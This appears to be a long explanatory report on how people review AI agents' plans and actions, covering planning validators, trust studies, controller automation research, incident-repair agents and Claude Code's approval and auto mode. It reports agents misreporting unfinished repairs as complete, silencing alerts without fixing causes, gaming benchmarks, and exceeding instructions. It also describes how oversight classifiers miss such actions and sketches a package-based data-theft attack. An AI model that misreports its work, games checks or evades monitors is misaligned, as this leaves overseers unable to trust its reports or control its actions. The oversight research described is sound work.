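Encoding the opening hours requires giving clinic deliveries the precondition that it is before 17:00 and giving driving the effect of moving the clock forward. The program would then reject the 90 km route and accept a third, 95 km route from the clinic to the school to the pharmacy.

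### A language model proposes, a validator checks

Planning researchers write such problems in a formal language called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), and a program called VAL can validate the plans. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, combine this kind of checking with a language model that proposes plans:

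1. The language model writes a candidate plan.
2. Other components translate the plan into the form that each checking program, or critic, needs.
3. Hard critics check correctness, including the order of events, the timing and the use of resources. Soft critics judge matters such as style and the user's preferences.
4. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
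5. The plan can go to the user or be executed once every hard critic accepts it.

A critic's feedback can range from "try again" to a full list of faults or a suggested alternative. With feedback from VAL, language models solved 82% of a set of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds, and 70% of logistics problems. GPT-4 alone solved about a third of the block-stacking problems.

These results are for models from 2023 and 2024, so the paper's title is a poor guide to what current models can do. A validator is still useful with a stronger model, because any plan that passes is correct according to the encoded rules, no matter who or what wrote it.

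A second language model cannot offer the same guarantee. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) points out that a model judging a plan may be unable to solve the problem itself, and so unable to recognize a wrong solution, unless it has proved better than the planner. The paper also reports errors in the official answers of a Google planning benchmark, which shows that even specialists can encode a task wrongly.

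Many faults in model-written plans are simple enough for a validator to find immediately. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) reports that 58.3% of the invalid plans in its tests broke a rule at the first action, so someone checking a plan by hand could start by comparing its first step with the actual situation.

### What remains for the person

Kambhampati and colleagues involve people at two points. An expert checks the rules once for each field of work, and the user completes the description of each new problem. For the van, a dispatcher would confirm the rules about range and opening hours once, then specify each day's parcels and whether the van must return. People stay out of the loop of proposing and correcting plans because checking every attempt would take too much time, and a person who keeps prompting until the plan is right may be supplying the solution without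 realizing it.

However, after the expert approves the rules, they may change or a road may close. A reviewer of a validated plan therefore helps most by asking what could make it fail that the program doesn't account for. Programmers looking for silent faults need to ask much the same question.

One reviewer may not know enough to check a plan alone. Kambhampati and colleagues describe planning for NASA missions, where several people and programs each check a plan from a different perspective and can at best report no objection. In the delivery example, the clinic's receptionist might spot a problem that an experienced driver would miss.

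People do not always follow a correct verdict. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 members of the public to accept or reject plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Half of GPT-4o's plans were wrong. Participants judged 76% of GPT-4o's plans correctly on their own, and 88% when they first saw a verdict with a reason, such as that the robot had failed to move a particular ball. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the explanation, but participants could have judged every plan correctly just by following the verdict. They went against it about one time in eight. When a validator finds that a plan breaks a hard rule, the system should therefore block the plan rather than only advise the reviewer to reject it.

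In another condition, participants chose a line of the plan and had GPT-4o rewrite everything from there. They then judged 69% of plans correctly, not clearly different from 76%, but tended to trust the planner more. Chen and colleagues suspect that people assume a revised plan must be better.

### Editing the plan or approving each action

Developers often work on a plan with a coding agent before it starts, and Magentic-UI lets its users do the same. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this helps, and whether people should also approve each action as the agent carries out the plan. The study analysed results from 248 people recruited online, who did six everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, in a simulation with no real money.

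Participants were in one of four groups. Some could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Others had to accept the plan, but could approve each action before it ran, ask for a different one or specify it themselves. A third group could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The table shows how often the final result was correct:

| Task | Starting plan | Neither | Approve actions | Edit plan | Both |
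|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | Sound | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages do not differ significantly, but the results on some individual tasks do. The currency task required two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it always left out one transaction. Splitting the step fixed this, but few people did so. People who could only approve actions could not add the missing transaction, and all of them failed the task.

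In the trip task, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. People could prevent this when approving each action, but not by editing the plan. Even so, more than three quarters of those who could approve each action ended up with a wrong result.

Editing also lowered the average quality of all three sound plans, and people who edited the plan for setting alarms got worse results. Some decline was to be expected, because a plan with the highest possible rating can only get worse. Still, asking people to improve every plan is unwise if most plans are already good.

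An agent can take the wrong actions even when its plan is sound. Of 717 cases where the plan had the top rating, 235 (33%) ended in a wrong result, nearly always because the agent got a detail such as a date or amount wrong or failed to produce a valid action. A current agent would probably make fewer such mistakes. He et al. suggest showing the predicted action beside each step of the plan, which would let a reviewer see both before anything runs.

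### Why involvement did not improve trust

He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the correct outcome. They counted trust as appropriate if a participant trusted a top-rated plan or distrusted any other. On average, trust was appropriate 50–51% of the time in all four groups, and someone who trusted all six starting plans would have scored 50%. Among participants who could not edit the plans, only 3–21% distrusted any given flawed plan.

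He et al. think the plans were convincing because they were clearly organized and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". People who edited plans felt less confident about them but were no better at telling which plans deserved trust.

The measure is harsh on some participants, however. When nobody intervened, the credit card plan, which counted as flawed, led to the right result 78% of the time, while the trip plan, which counted as sound, did so only 6% of the time. Trusting the credit card plan was therefore reasonable. The flaw in the currency plan was also hard to see, because the plan included both transactions and the problem was how the software would read a step containing two. The tutorial had explained this, but a sensible person could easily overlook it. A program could have flagged the step.

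### When the computer suggests a route first

Few studies have tested professional planners in aviation, logistics or emergency response with current agents. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (August 2026) reviews 13 groups of transport systems for planning, simulation and working with people. Some depend on human approval, and three rely on an outside user to validate or carry out their output. This shows that designers expect experts to check plans, but not how well experts check them. The best evidence on that comes from studies of older software.

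In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994), 30 airline pilots changed the routes of simulated flights to avoid storms. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Ten could only sketch their own routes, and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had all these tools, but the computer suggested a route at the start.

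In the first case, every pilot went north of the storm. In each group with computer-generated routes, nine of the ten pilots accepted the computer's route, which passed close to the storm. Only two of the ten who sketched their routes chose that one, and six stayed farther north. Both routes were acceptable. The pilots who sketched had to choose each leg on a close-up map, where they could see how near the storm was, and several considered that it might move. Most of the others looked at the whole route on a national map and decided that it was fine.

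The computer's routes helped in the second case. Of the 20 pilots who had them, 19 went north. Four pilots who sketched their own routes went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers had not checked the winds.

Layton and colleagues designed the third case so that the computer would give bad advice. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could grow together.

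| Third case | Sketched only | Could ask for a route | Saw a suggestion first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With ten pilots per group, the difference between one and four poor choices could easily be due to chance, so the pilots' reasoning is more informative. Nearly everyone who saw a suggestion first also worked out an alternative, so they were not accepting it blindly. Several rejected the western route because of moderate turbulence near the end, then went back to the computer's route without examining it as critically. One later said he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

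Sketching did not guarantee a good plan either. One pilot decided on one leg at a time and ended up choosing the eastern route, and another went all the way around the storm, using 24% more fuel than the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore reject the simple rule that people should do more of the work themselves. They suggest that the computer show the best route in each direction and warn when a route passes close to a developing storm. They also caution that people may consider only the routes on the screen, much as radiologists seemed to do with a ranked list of diagnoses.

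The fourth case had no single right answer. The northern route was slightly shorter, but the storm was moving toward it, and ten of the 30 pilots chose to go south even though it took about 2% more fuel. A reviewer who rejects the computer's plan may value safety differently.

### When controllers reject a workable solution

Air traffic controllers have to act when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. In *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), 16 controllers in Ireland, including a few trainees, first resolved such conflicts by themselves. Weeks later, they saw the same traffic with the map rotated and the place names changed, and had 15 seconds to respond to each proposed solution. They believed the proposals came from a computer, but half were replays of their own solutions and half were different but workable solutions from colleagues.

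The controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. Since all the solutions were workable, the 34% they rejected overall were, in a sense, false rejections. These rejections did less harm than the decision rule assumes, because a controller who rejected a solution could implement another straight away.

Controllers also accepted proposals more often in heavy traffic (74.6%) than in light traffic (57.0%). When busy, they may have found the help more useful or examined it less. If they examined it less, they would also be more likely to accept a dangerous proposal.

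According to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, air traffic controllers rejected 61 of 256 replays of their own solutions. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) investigated why in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. They had 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, solve the same conflict four times in disguised form. Ten followed the same general approach every time, but only three always turned one aircraft to the right. A replay could therefore match a controller's usual approach but differ from what they wanted to do that day. Five experienced controllers also received advice labelled as coming from either a person or a computer. They said they preferred the human adviser, but their decisions showed no clear preference, so prejudice against computers probably does not explain the rejections.

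A later experiment used machine-learning models to propose solutions. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues analysed the responses of 32 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden to three kinds of advice. One followed the controller's own habits, another followed the group's, and the third was designed to keep aircraft safely apart with little deviation from their routes, regardless of habits. The Italian controllers agreed most with this third kind in one traffic situation, and the Swedish controllers agreed least with it in another.

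The distance between the aircraft seems to explain much of this. The advice that ignored controllers' habits had a target gap of 6.6–7.7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden, and controllers generally responded better when the gap was close to the one they usually chose. Adding a diagram and a written explanation did not raise acceptance overall. It tended to make controllers who preferred a different gap less favourable to the advice, probably because it made the target gap clearer. An explanation is useful if it leads a reviewer to change an unsuitable plan, even though the acceptance rate falls.

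Westin warns that matching a controller's habits can increase trust in a system regardless of its reliability. The Irish experiment contained no unsafe proposals, so it cannot show whether controllers would catch one that looked like their own work. After an organization adapts an agent to its reviewers, the acceptance rate could rise because the plans have improved or because reviewers are less likely to question them. The organization should therefore include some unsafe plans in the familiar style during simulations.

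## How do engineers review an agent's account of a fault and its proposed repair?

In recent tests, the better agents found the root cause of roughly 45–75% of computer faults. Their repairs sometimes silenced an alarm without removing its cause. Engineers at Meta already use an agent's diagnoses and choose the repairs themselves. There seem to be no published figures on how often on-call engineers accept a wrong diagnosis.

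### From alert to recovery

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping computer systems running. With an agent involved, a fault typically goes through seven steps:

1. Monitoring software raises an alert, for instance because a shop's checkout is failing.
2. The agent collects logs (records of events), metrics (measurements such as memory use) and traces (the paths of requests through the system).
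3. It states a root cause, the fault that set off the others.
4. It proposes a repair.
5. An engineer approves, edits or rejects the repair.
6. The agent or the engineer carries it out.
7. Someone checks whether the system has recovered.

A repair that stops the errors can make a wrong diagnosis look right. Suppose a checkout program starts with 2 GB of memory in use and crashes at 4 GB. Yesterday's update introduced a leak of 0.25 GB an hour, so the program crashes after eight hours. The agent sees that traffic was heavy at the time, blames the traffic and proposes a restart. The engineer approves, the errors stop within a minute, and the incident report lists heavy traffic as the cause. The restart freed the leaked memory but didn't fix the leak, so the program crashes again eight hours later.

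The restart would have stopped the errors under either explanation, so its success couldn't show which was right, but memory use could. Two hours after the restart, with traffic back to normal, memory use should be 2.5 GB if there is a leak and about 2 GB if the traffic explanation is right. Before approving a restart, a reviewer can ask the agent for a prediction like this, which would fail if the diagnosis were wrong.

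Benchmarks can also count a fault as resolved when the defect remains. *ITBench* (Jha and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents resolved 11.4% of simulated reliability faults, but it counted a fault as resolved when its alert cleared. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that a script that keeps restarting programs can "solve" 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing the defect.

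Clark and colleagues' own benchmark has 90 faults and checks both that the fault is gone and that the system is healthy. Even on this benchmark, a successful repair is only weak evidence that the diagnosis was correct. The coding agent Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, diagnosed 72.6% of faults correctly, repaired 75.6%, and did both for 60.7%. Its diagnosis was therefore correct for 80% of the faults it repaired, so learning that a repair had worked would raise an engineer's confidence in the diagnosis only from 73% to 80%. Some agents corrected a wrong diagnosis while working on the repair. Others matched a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy without understanding the cause.

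Across the agents tested, repairs succeeded 68–89% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22–62% after a wrong one. The earlier calculation of p used 85% and 10%, so it may underestimate how often repairs succeed after a wrong diagnosis when the agent can try several.

Engineers also misread such evidence. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu et al., 2026) describes an engineer at a large cloud provider who saw active database sessions fall from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database hadn't helped. Processor use in a different program had jumped from 1.6% to 98%, and restarting that program restored the service. Six days later, the engineer used this experience to resolve a similar alert quickly with another restart. Blaming the program was a better diagnosis than blaming the database, but neither restart explains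 what had overloaded the processor.

### How often agents find the cause

Huang and colleagues tested general coding agents on OpenRCA, in which an agent must find the cause of a failure from recorded logs, metrics and traces. A related test, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), measures whether agents can identify the components responsible for a fault. No leading model reached 50% when it appeared in May. By late November, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page was 56.2%. The original ITBench figure of 11.4% measured something else, so comparing it with 56.2% overstates the progress.

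| Test | Task | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | Find the cause in recorded data | GLM-5.2 | 46.1% |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 44.9% |
| ITBench-AA | Name the responsible components from recorded data | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% |
| | | Step 5 Preview | 55.6% |
| SREGym | Diagnose a fault in a live system | Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% |
| | | GPT-5.4 | 70.0% |

Agents do worse on unfamiliar faults. On SREGym's 34 problems from ITBench and another benchmark, AIOpsLab, the best diagnosis rate was 76.5% and the best repair rate was 83.3%. On 13 problems with new kinds of failure, Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 28.2% of runs, compared with 60.8% on the older problems. One new problem involved a disk that sometimes failed to read data. Two of the agents tried it three times each, blamed the application every time and never proposed checking the disk. These models are no longer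 the newest, but an organization should still expect an agent to do worse on unfamiliar faults than its record on routine ones suggests.

Agents make some errors because they lack local knowledge. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, an agent blamed a network-error counter because it had jumped the most, but that counter was always erratic under load. The real cause was an overloaded processor, whose reading had changed less but was normally close to zero. An engineer who knew the system might have seen this at once.

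A diagnosis can also sound specific while containing little information about the cause. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a model's diagnosis correctly identified that file uploads were failing, but gave the cause as a "backend service, API, or database". The real cause was a configuration change in the software that distributes traffic between servers. Automatic scoring still rated the diagnosis highly because it shared many words with the correct answer. A reviewer should ignore the part that restates the symptom and check whether the rest could guide a repair.

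### A correct diagnosis and a failed repair

In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) gave ten current agents up to an hour to repair faults in live copies of business software. After each repair, the researchers kept traffic running for three minutes, restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again, and checked that the agent hadn't changed anything outside its permitted scope. The best configuration, using GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time.

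Many of the failures would have looked like successes to someone watching the alert. In 782 of the 1,948 failures, the repair didn't last through a restart or the next trigger. In 756, some of which were also among those 782, the agent declared the work finished while the service was still outside its normal limits. On tasks with several faults, agents often carried out only part of the repair, and they declared 549 of 595 such partial repairs complete.

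Even when agents took every action in the reference solution, only 59% of attempts passed. About half of the failed attempts stopped before the system had recovered, often leaving a backlog or damaged records. Most of the others broke a safety rule, for example by raising a connection limit too far after setting it correctly. An engineer who approves a repair should therefore also decide what the agent must not change afterwards and which readings will count as recovery.

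Fu and colleagues cite two other benchmarks with similar findings. In R2Act, 39.5–62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid repair. In DBA-Bench, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. This suggests that an experienced administrator could improve many of an agent's proposals, although the administrators in the benchmark made repairs rather than reviewing them. Results also vary greatly between tests. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), where agents maintain a system as it changes, the best method using GPT-5.6 Luna resolved only 2 of 59 faults from start to finish.

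### Diagnoses in daily use at Meta

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence from engineers' daily work. It describes an agent of the same name that investigates faults in Meta's large computer systems and has been used in several thousand incidents. The agent reports possible causes with links to the evidence, but it can't make repairs.

Diviner identified the exact cause in 45% of scored cases and gave a useful direction in 60%. An AI judge scored the cases, and two experts independently scored a sample as a check. If every exact diagnosis also counts as a useful direction, about 15% of reports pointed to the right area but missed the cause. An engineer can use such a report to decide where to look next, but it is a poor basis for approving a repair. Accuracy ranged from 55% for infrastructure, hardware and network faults to 25% for faulty experiment rollouts.

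Incidents in which engineers used Diviner took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation. The comparison is observational, so differences in staffing or kinds of incident may explain part of the reduction. Among teams that hadn't written diagnostic procedures for the agent, the reduction was only 0–10%.

The paper also reports a 90% acceptance rate for proposed updates to Diviner's stored procedures that had already passed automatic checks. This rate doesn't measure how often engineers accepted a diagnosis or acted on a wrong one, so the paper provides neither a catch rate nor a false rejection rate.

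Diviner's rules about evidence would serve a human reviewer well too:

| What the agent has | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A search for errors that timed out or lacked permission | Nothing about whether errors occurred |
| A valid search that found no errors | No recorded errors in that place and period |
| A similar incident from last month | A cause worth testing |
| A reversal of the suspected change that didn't restore service | Doubt that the change was the only cause |

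An agent can also reach a correct diagnosis with too little evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) scores both an agent's answer and the evidence it collects. Fu and colleagues report root-cause accuracy of 0.76 on that benchmark, but a score of only 0.38 for completeness of evidence. A reviewer who checks the linked evidence may therefore reject some correct diagnoses, which is a reason to ask for the missing reading before rejecting one.

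### A charging system that acts on its own confidence

Cherifi (2026), in *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management*, presents a system that can repair faults without approval. What happens depends on its confidence in the proposed action:

| Confidence | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | Acts and records the action |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | Acts and notifies an operator |
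| 0.70 to 0.85 | Recommends the action and waits up to four hours for approval |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | Passes the case to a person with the full context |
| Below 0.50 | Requires a human expert |

Ten signals determine the confidence score. Five raise it, including how often the action resolved similar incidents and how well the readings match a known fault, and the other five lower it, including contradictory documents and a failed automatic action at the same station in the previous 24 hours. Cherifi fitted the weights by logistic regression on 2,000 labelled pairs of actions and outcomes, then recalibrated the scores.

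Cherifi's rule is to set each threshold at the lowest value above which actions fail no more often than a set limit. The paper does not show how this rule produces 0.90, 0.85 or 0.70. The rule limits only the average failure rate above the threshold. If the scores are well calibrated, an action scored 0.86 fails about one time in seven, even if most actions above the 0.85 threshold are much safer.

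The right threshold also depends on the costs of reviews and errors. Under the earlier rule, 1 − c/L, a threshold of 0.85 suits errors that cost about 6.7 times as much as a review. An unnecessary attempt to reconnect a charger probably costs less than that, and a wrong configuration change could cost far more.

Some actions need a person however confident the system is, such as switching high-voltage equipment or overriding heat protection. Firmware updates also need confirmation, because a failed update can disable a charger. In one of the paper's training examples, the system diagnoses a firmware bug with 0.89 confidence and proposes a patch. Based on confidence alone, it would install the patch and notify an operator, but the firmware rule makes it wait for confirmation.

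The evidence comes from a controlled test on 18,000 labelled incidents, with no field data. The system resolved 78% of them without a person, and 87.6% of its diagnoses were right. Cherifi both designed and evaluated the system, and balanced the mix of faults for the test, so results on a real network could be quite different. The test measured the agent's performance, so it can't show how well operators would judge the recommendations that need their approval.

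### Replaying a run to test an intervention

Approval before execution helps only if changing the action at that point would change the result. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test this by replaying agents' failed runs in a simulated online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and email customers. They restore the shop to its exact state before a chosen step, replace the agent's action and let the same agent continue, five times in all. Agents sometimes succeed on a second try anyway, so the researchers also replay the original action as a placebo:

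effect = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

In one run, the agent failed to send a customer a complete email about compensation. When several models corrected the email, the agent succeeded five times out of five, compared with one in five for the placebo, an effect of +80 percentage points. Another model changed the refund in the previous step. The agent then failed all five times, but succeeded in three of five placebo runs, which replayed the original refund, so the effect was −60 points. Without the placebo, this change would have looked useless rather than harmful.

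Five AI supervisors then reviewed 87 recorded runs without access to the outcomes. Before each irreversible action, a supervisor could allow it or replace it, with one replacement allowed per run.

| Supervisor | Intervened in runs heading for failure | Effect on those runs | Intervened in runs heading for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
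| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

None of these supervisors raised the success rate on failing runs by even half, although counting interventions would make them look almost perfect. GPT-6.1 Sol did better, at +45.2 points, when it saw the whole run afterwards and knew that the run had failed. During live runs, it often intervened early by making the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still make the same mistake later. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference.

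These results can't be used to estimate how well people would do, because people might tire over the 17 checkpoints in an average run, and failures would be rarer with a reliable agent. The experiment shows that some runs are hard to rescue with one correction. For 5 of the 62 failures, none of the 13 models found a repair, even with the full record of the failed run. The same method would work with engineers as supervisors, and could test whether the engineers who best explain past incidents are also best at stopping new ones.

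### Trying a repair before full execution

Engineers can't rewind a live system as they can a simulation, but they can test parts of a repair before applying it. Suppose an agent concludes that a shop's 40 servers have too few database connections and proposes raising the limit on each server from 20 to 50. The database accepts 1,000 connections in total.

A dry run carries out a command's checks without making the change. It could reveal a misspelled setting, a missing permission or an unexpected server on the list, but not whether more connections would fix the fault.

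A preview compares the current state with the proposed one. The change "20 → 50" would raise the total from 800 to 2,000, twice what the database accepts, yet it looks harmless on its own. The preview should also show the total, so that the reviewer doesn't have to think of calculating it. Because the system may change while the proposal awaits approval, software should check just before execution that the current state still matches the preview's starting state, and ask for approval again if it doesn't.

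A staged rollout applies the change to a few servers first, but this can miss a fault that appears only when more servers are changed. Changing two servers would raise total database connections to only 860, so the first stage would pass. Changing the seventh would push the total above 1,000, and the database would start refusing connections from all 40 servers. A small first stage can also miss rare faults. If a change corrupts one order in 100,000, a stage that handles 10,000 orders has less than a 10% chance of corrupting any. A short stage can miss faults that develop slowly, and 30 minutes would not be long enough to expose the memory leak in the checkout program.

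A staged rollout can also test the diagnosis. For the leak, engineers could restart every server but remove yesterday's update from only half of them. If memory use then keeps climbing only on the servers that still have the update, the update is very likely the cause. The servers that were only restarted serve the same purpose as the placebo in ReplayRCA.

Rollback returns a system to its earlier state when a repair fails. Cherifi's charging system saves the state, runs the repair one step at a time, and can restore the saved state if a step fails or takes too long. Cherifi writes that the system also reverses actions when the final check fails, but the published procedure doesn't do this. Once no retries remain, it reports success even if that check has failed. An engineer should test the rollback before relying on it to undo an approved repair that fails.

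An agent that can undo a repair can also try again. Clark and colleagues credit this for the high repair rate of Stratus, an agent built for site reliability engineering. With Sonnet 4.6 and no background disturbances, Stratus averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Each attempt changes a live system, so the engineer needs to know whether an approval covers one attempt or all of them. Rollback can't recall an email or restore deleted data that has no backup, so the reviewer has to catch those mistakes before the agent acts.

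## When can advance approval be reduced?

An organization can safely reduce advance approval for actions that do little harm and are easy to undo, once the agent has a long enough record on the same kind of work. People already approve nearly all the small requests coding agents make, and often miss the dangerous ones. Utah is testing a gradual reduction in physicians' approval of AI prescriptions, but even if the first stages find no errors, the true error rate could still be several percent.

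### How often people say yes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. The figure had reached 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected the agent's plans much more often, 39% of the time.

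A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. To measure the share of dangerous requests that reviewers catch, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic therefore had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured.

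Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The programmers in Dissanayake's experiment fixed 39% of silent faults, which were harder to see. But they were judging finished work, whereas these testers had to evaluate a command in the middle of another task.

The testers had no project of their own to protect, so working developers might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to replace approval requests, which interrupt its customers. The programmer Simon Willison responded to the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He agrees that constant requests do not make people safe, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

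Doctors often override warnings from prescribing software, such as those about drug interactions. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode 49–96% of alerts. In a 2014 study of outpatient care by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode about half of the alerts, and about half of those overrides were appropriate. These rates are not directly comparable with the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's requests, because a drug alert appears when software has found a possible problem, whereas Claude Code also asked about routine commands. Overriding 90% of drug alerts could therefore be more worrying than approving 97% of an agent's requests.

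### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people's supervision of Claude Code changed as they used it more, when it still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (each lasting from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

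Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. That may be partly true, but people interrupt for many reasons. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more guidance, so the higher rate doesn't show that they catch dangerous actions more often. An interruption also can't replace advance approval if the agent has already deleted the data.

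Agents can share some of this work by asking questions. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, but only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Among businesses that connect to Anthropic's models through its public interface, people seemed to be involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where a reviewer may also find mistakes harder to recognize.

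Some people remove the approval step themselves. In 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. For these users, an automatic check would often add review where there was none. An organization that requires approval for every action should find out how many of its staff have already turned approval off.

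### Would fewer requests get more attention?

One objection to frequent approval is that it becomes a formality in which the person clicks "yes", learns little about the action and is then responsible for it. Anthropic similarly argues that rules requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

Reducing the number of requests would probably help, but not enough by itself, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The usual argument for fewer requests is that people would judge more carefully if agents asked less often and about more important matters. The 39% rejection rate for plans and the fall in refusals after many requests are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. A person may reject a safe plan simply to get a different result, and the testers who had seen 50 requests may have differed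 from the others.

A filter also changes the mix of requests that people see. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which five are dangerous. If a filter passes 20 to a person, including four of the dangerous ones, the share of dangerous requests the person sees rises from 0.5% to 20%. People tend to notice faults more readily when faults are common. However, the fifth dangerous action runs without human review unless something else blocks it.

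Claude Code's auto mode can block actions without human review. Some actions, such as reading files, run without a check. For the rest, a separate AI model compares the action with the user's instructions and a list of forbidden kinds of action. The model doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

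Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) from the tester study. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so having a person also review every request would have raised the total to 943, an increase of less than one percentage point.

Auto mode did less well in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. It missed 17%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user knows what the instruction meant, so briefly asking them to clarify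 it would make better use of their attention than asking them to approve another routine command.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

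Some attacks could get past both a person and a filter. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running its tests. The command looks normal, but the download program steals data. Willison's preferred defence is to give the agent no access to data or tools that could cause harm. This also reduces the need for approval, since nobody has to review an action the agent cannot take.

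### Harm, reversal and a record

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, makes the case for reducing approval gradually. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that people can't approve every step of long tasks. They recommend placing human decisions at set points, based on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable. They also cite a Singapore government framework that asks for approval when a decision is high-stakes, an action is irreversible, the agent behaves unusually, or a limit set by the user applies.

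The companion report doesn't say how much reliability is enough. The answer depends on the harm, as in the decision rule. These examples show how the criteria might work together:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Likely harm if wrong | A reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that has a saved earlier version | Yes | Low | Review the finished work |
| Restart one of many servers | Mostly | A short interruption | Drop approval after a good record |
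| Email a customer | No | Low to moderate | Approve at first, then check samples |
| Change a dose of medicine | Only before it does harm | Possibly severe | Keep approval |
| Delete the only copy of a database | No | Severe | Keep approval, whatever the record |

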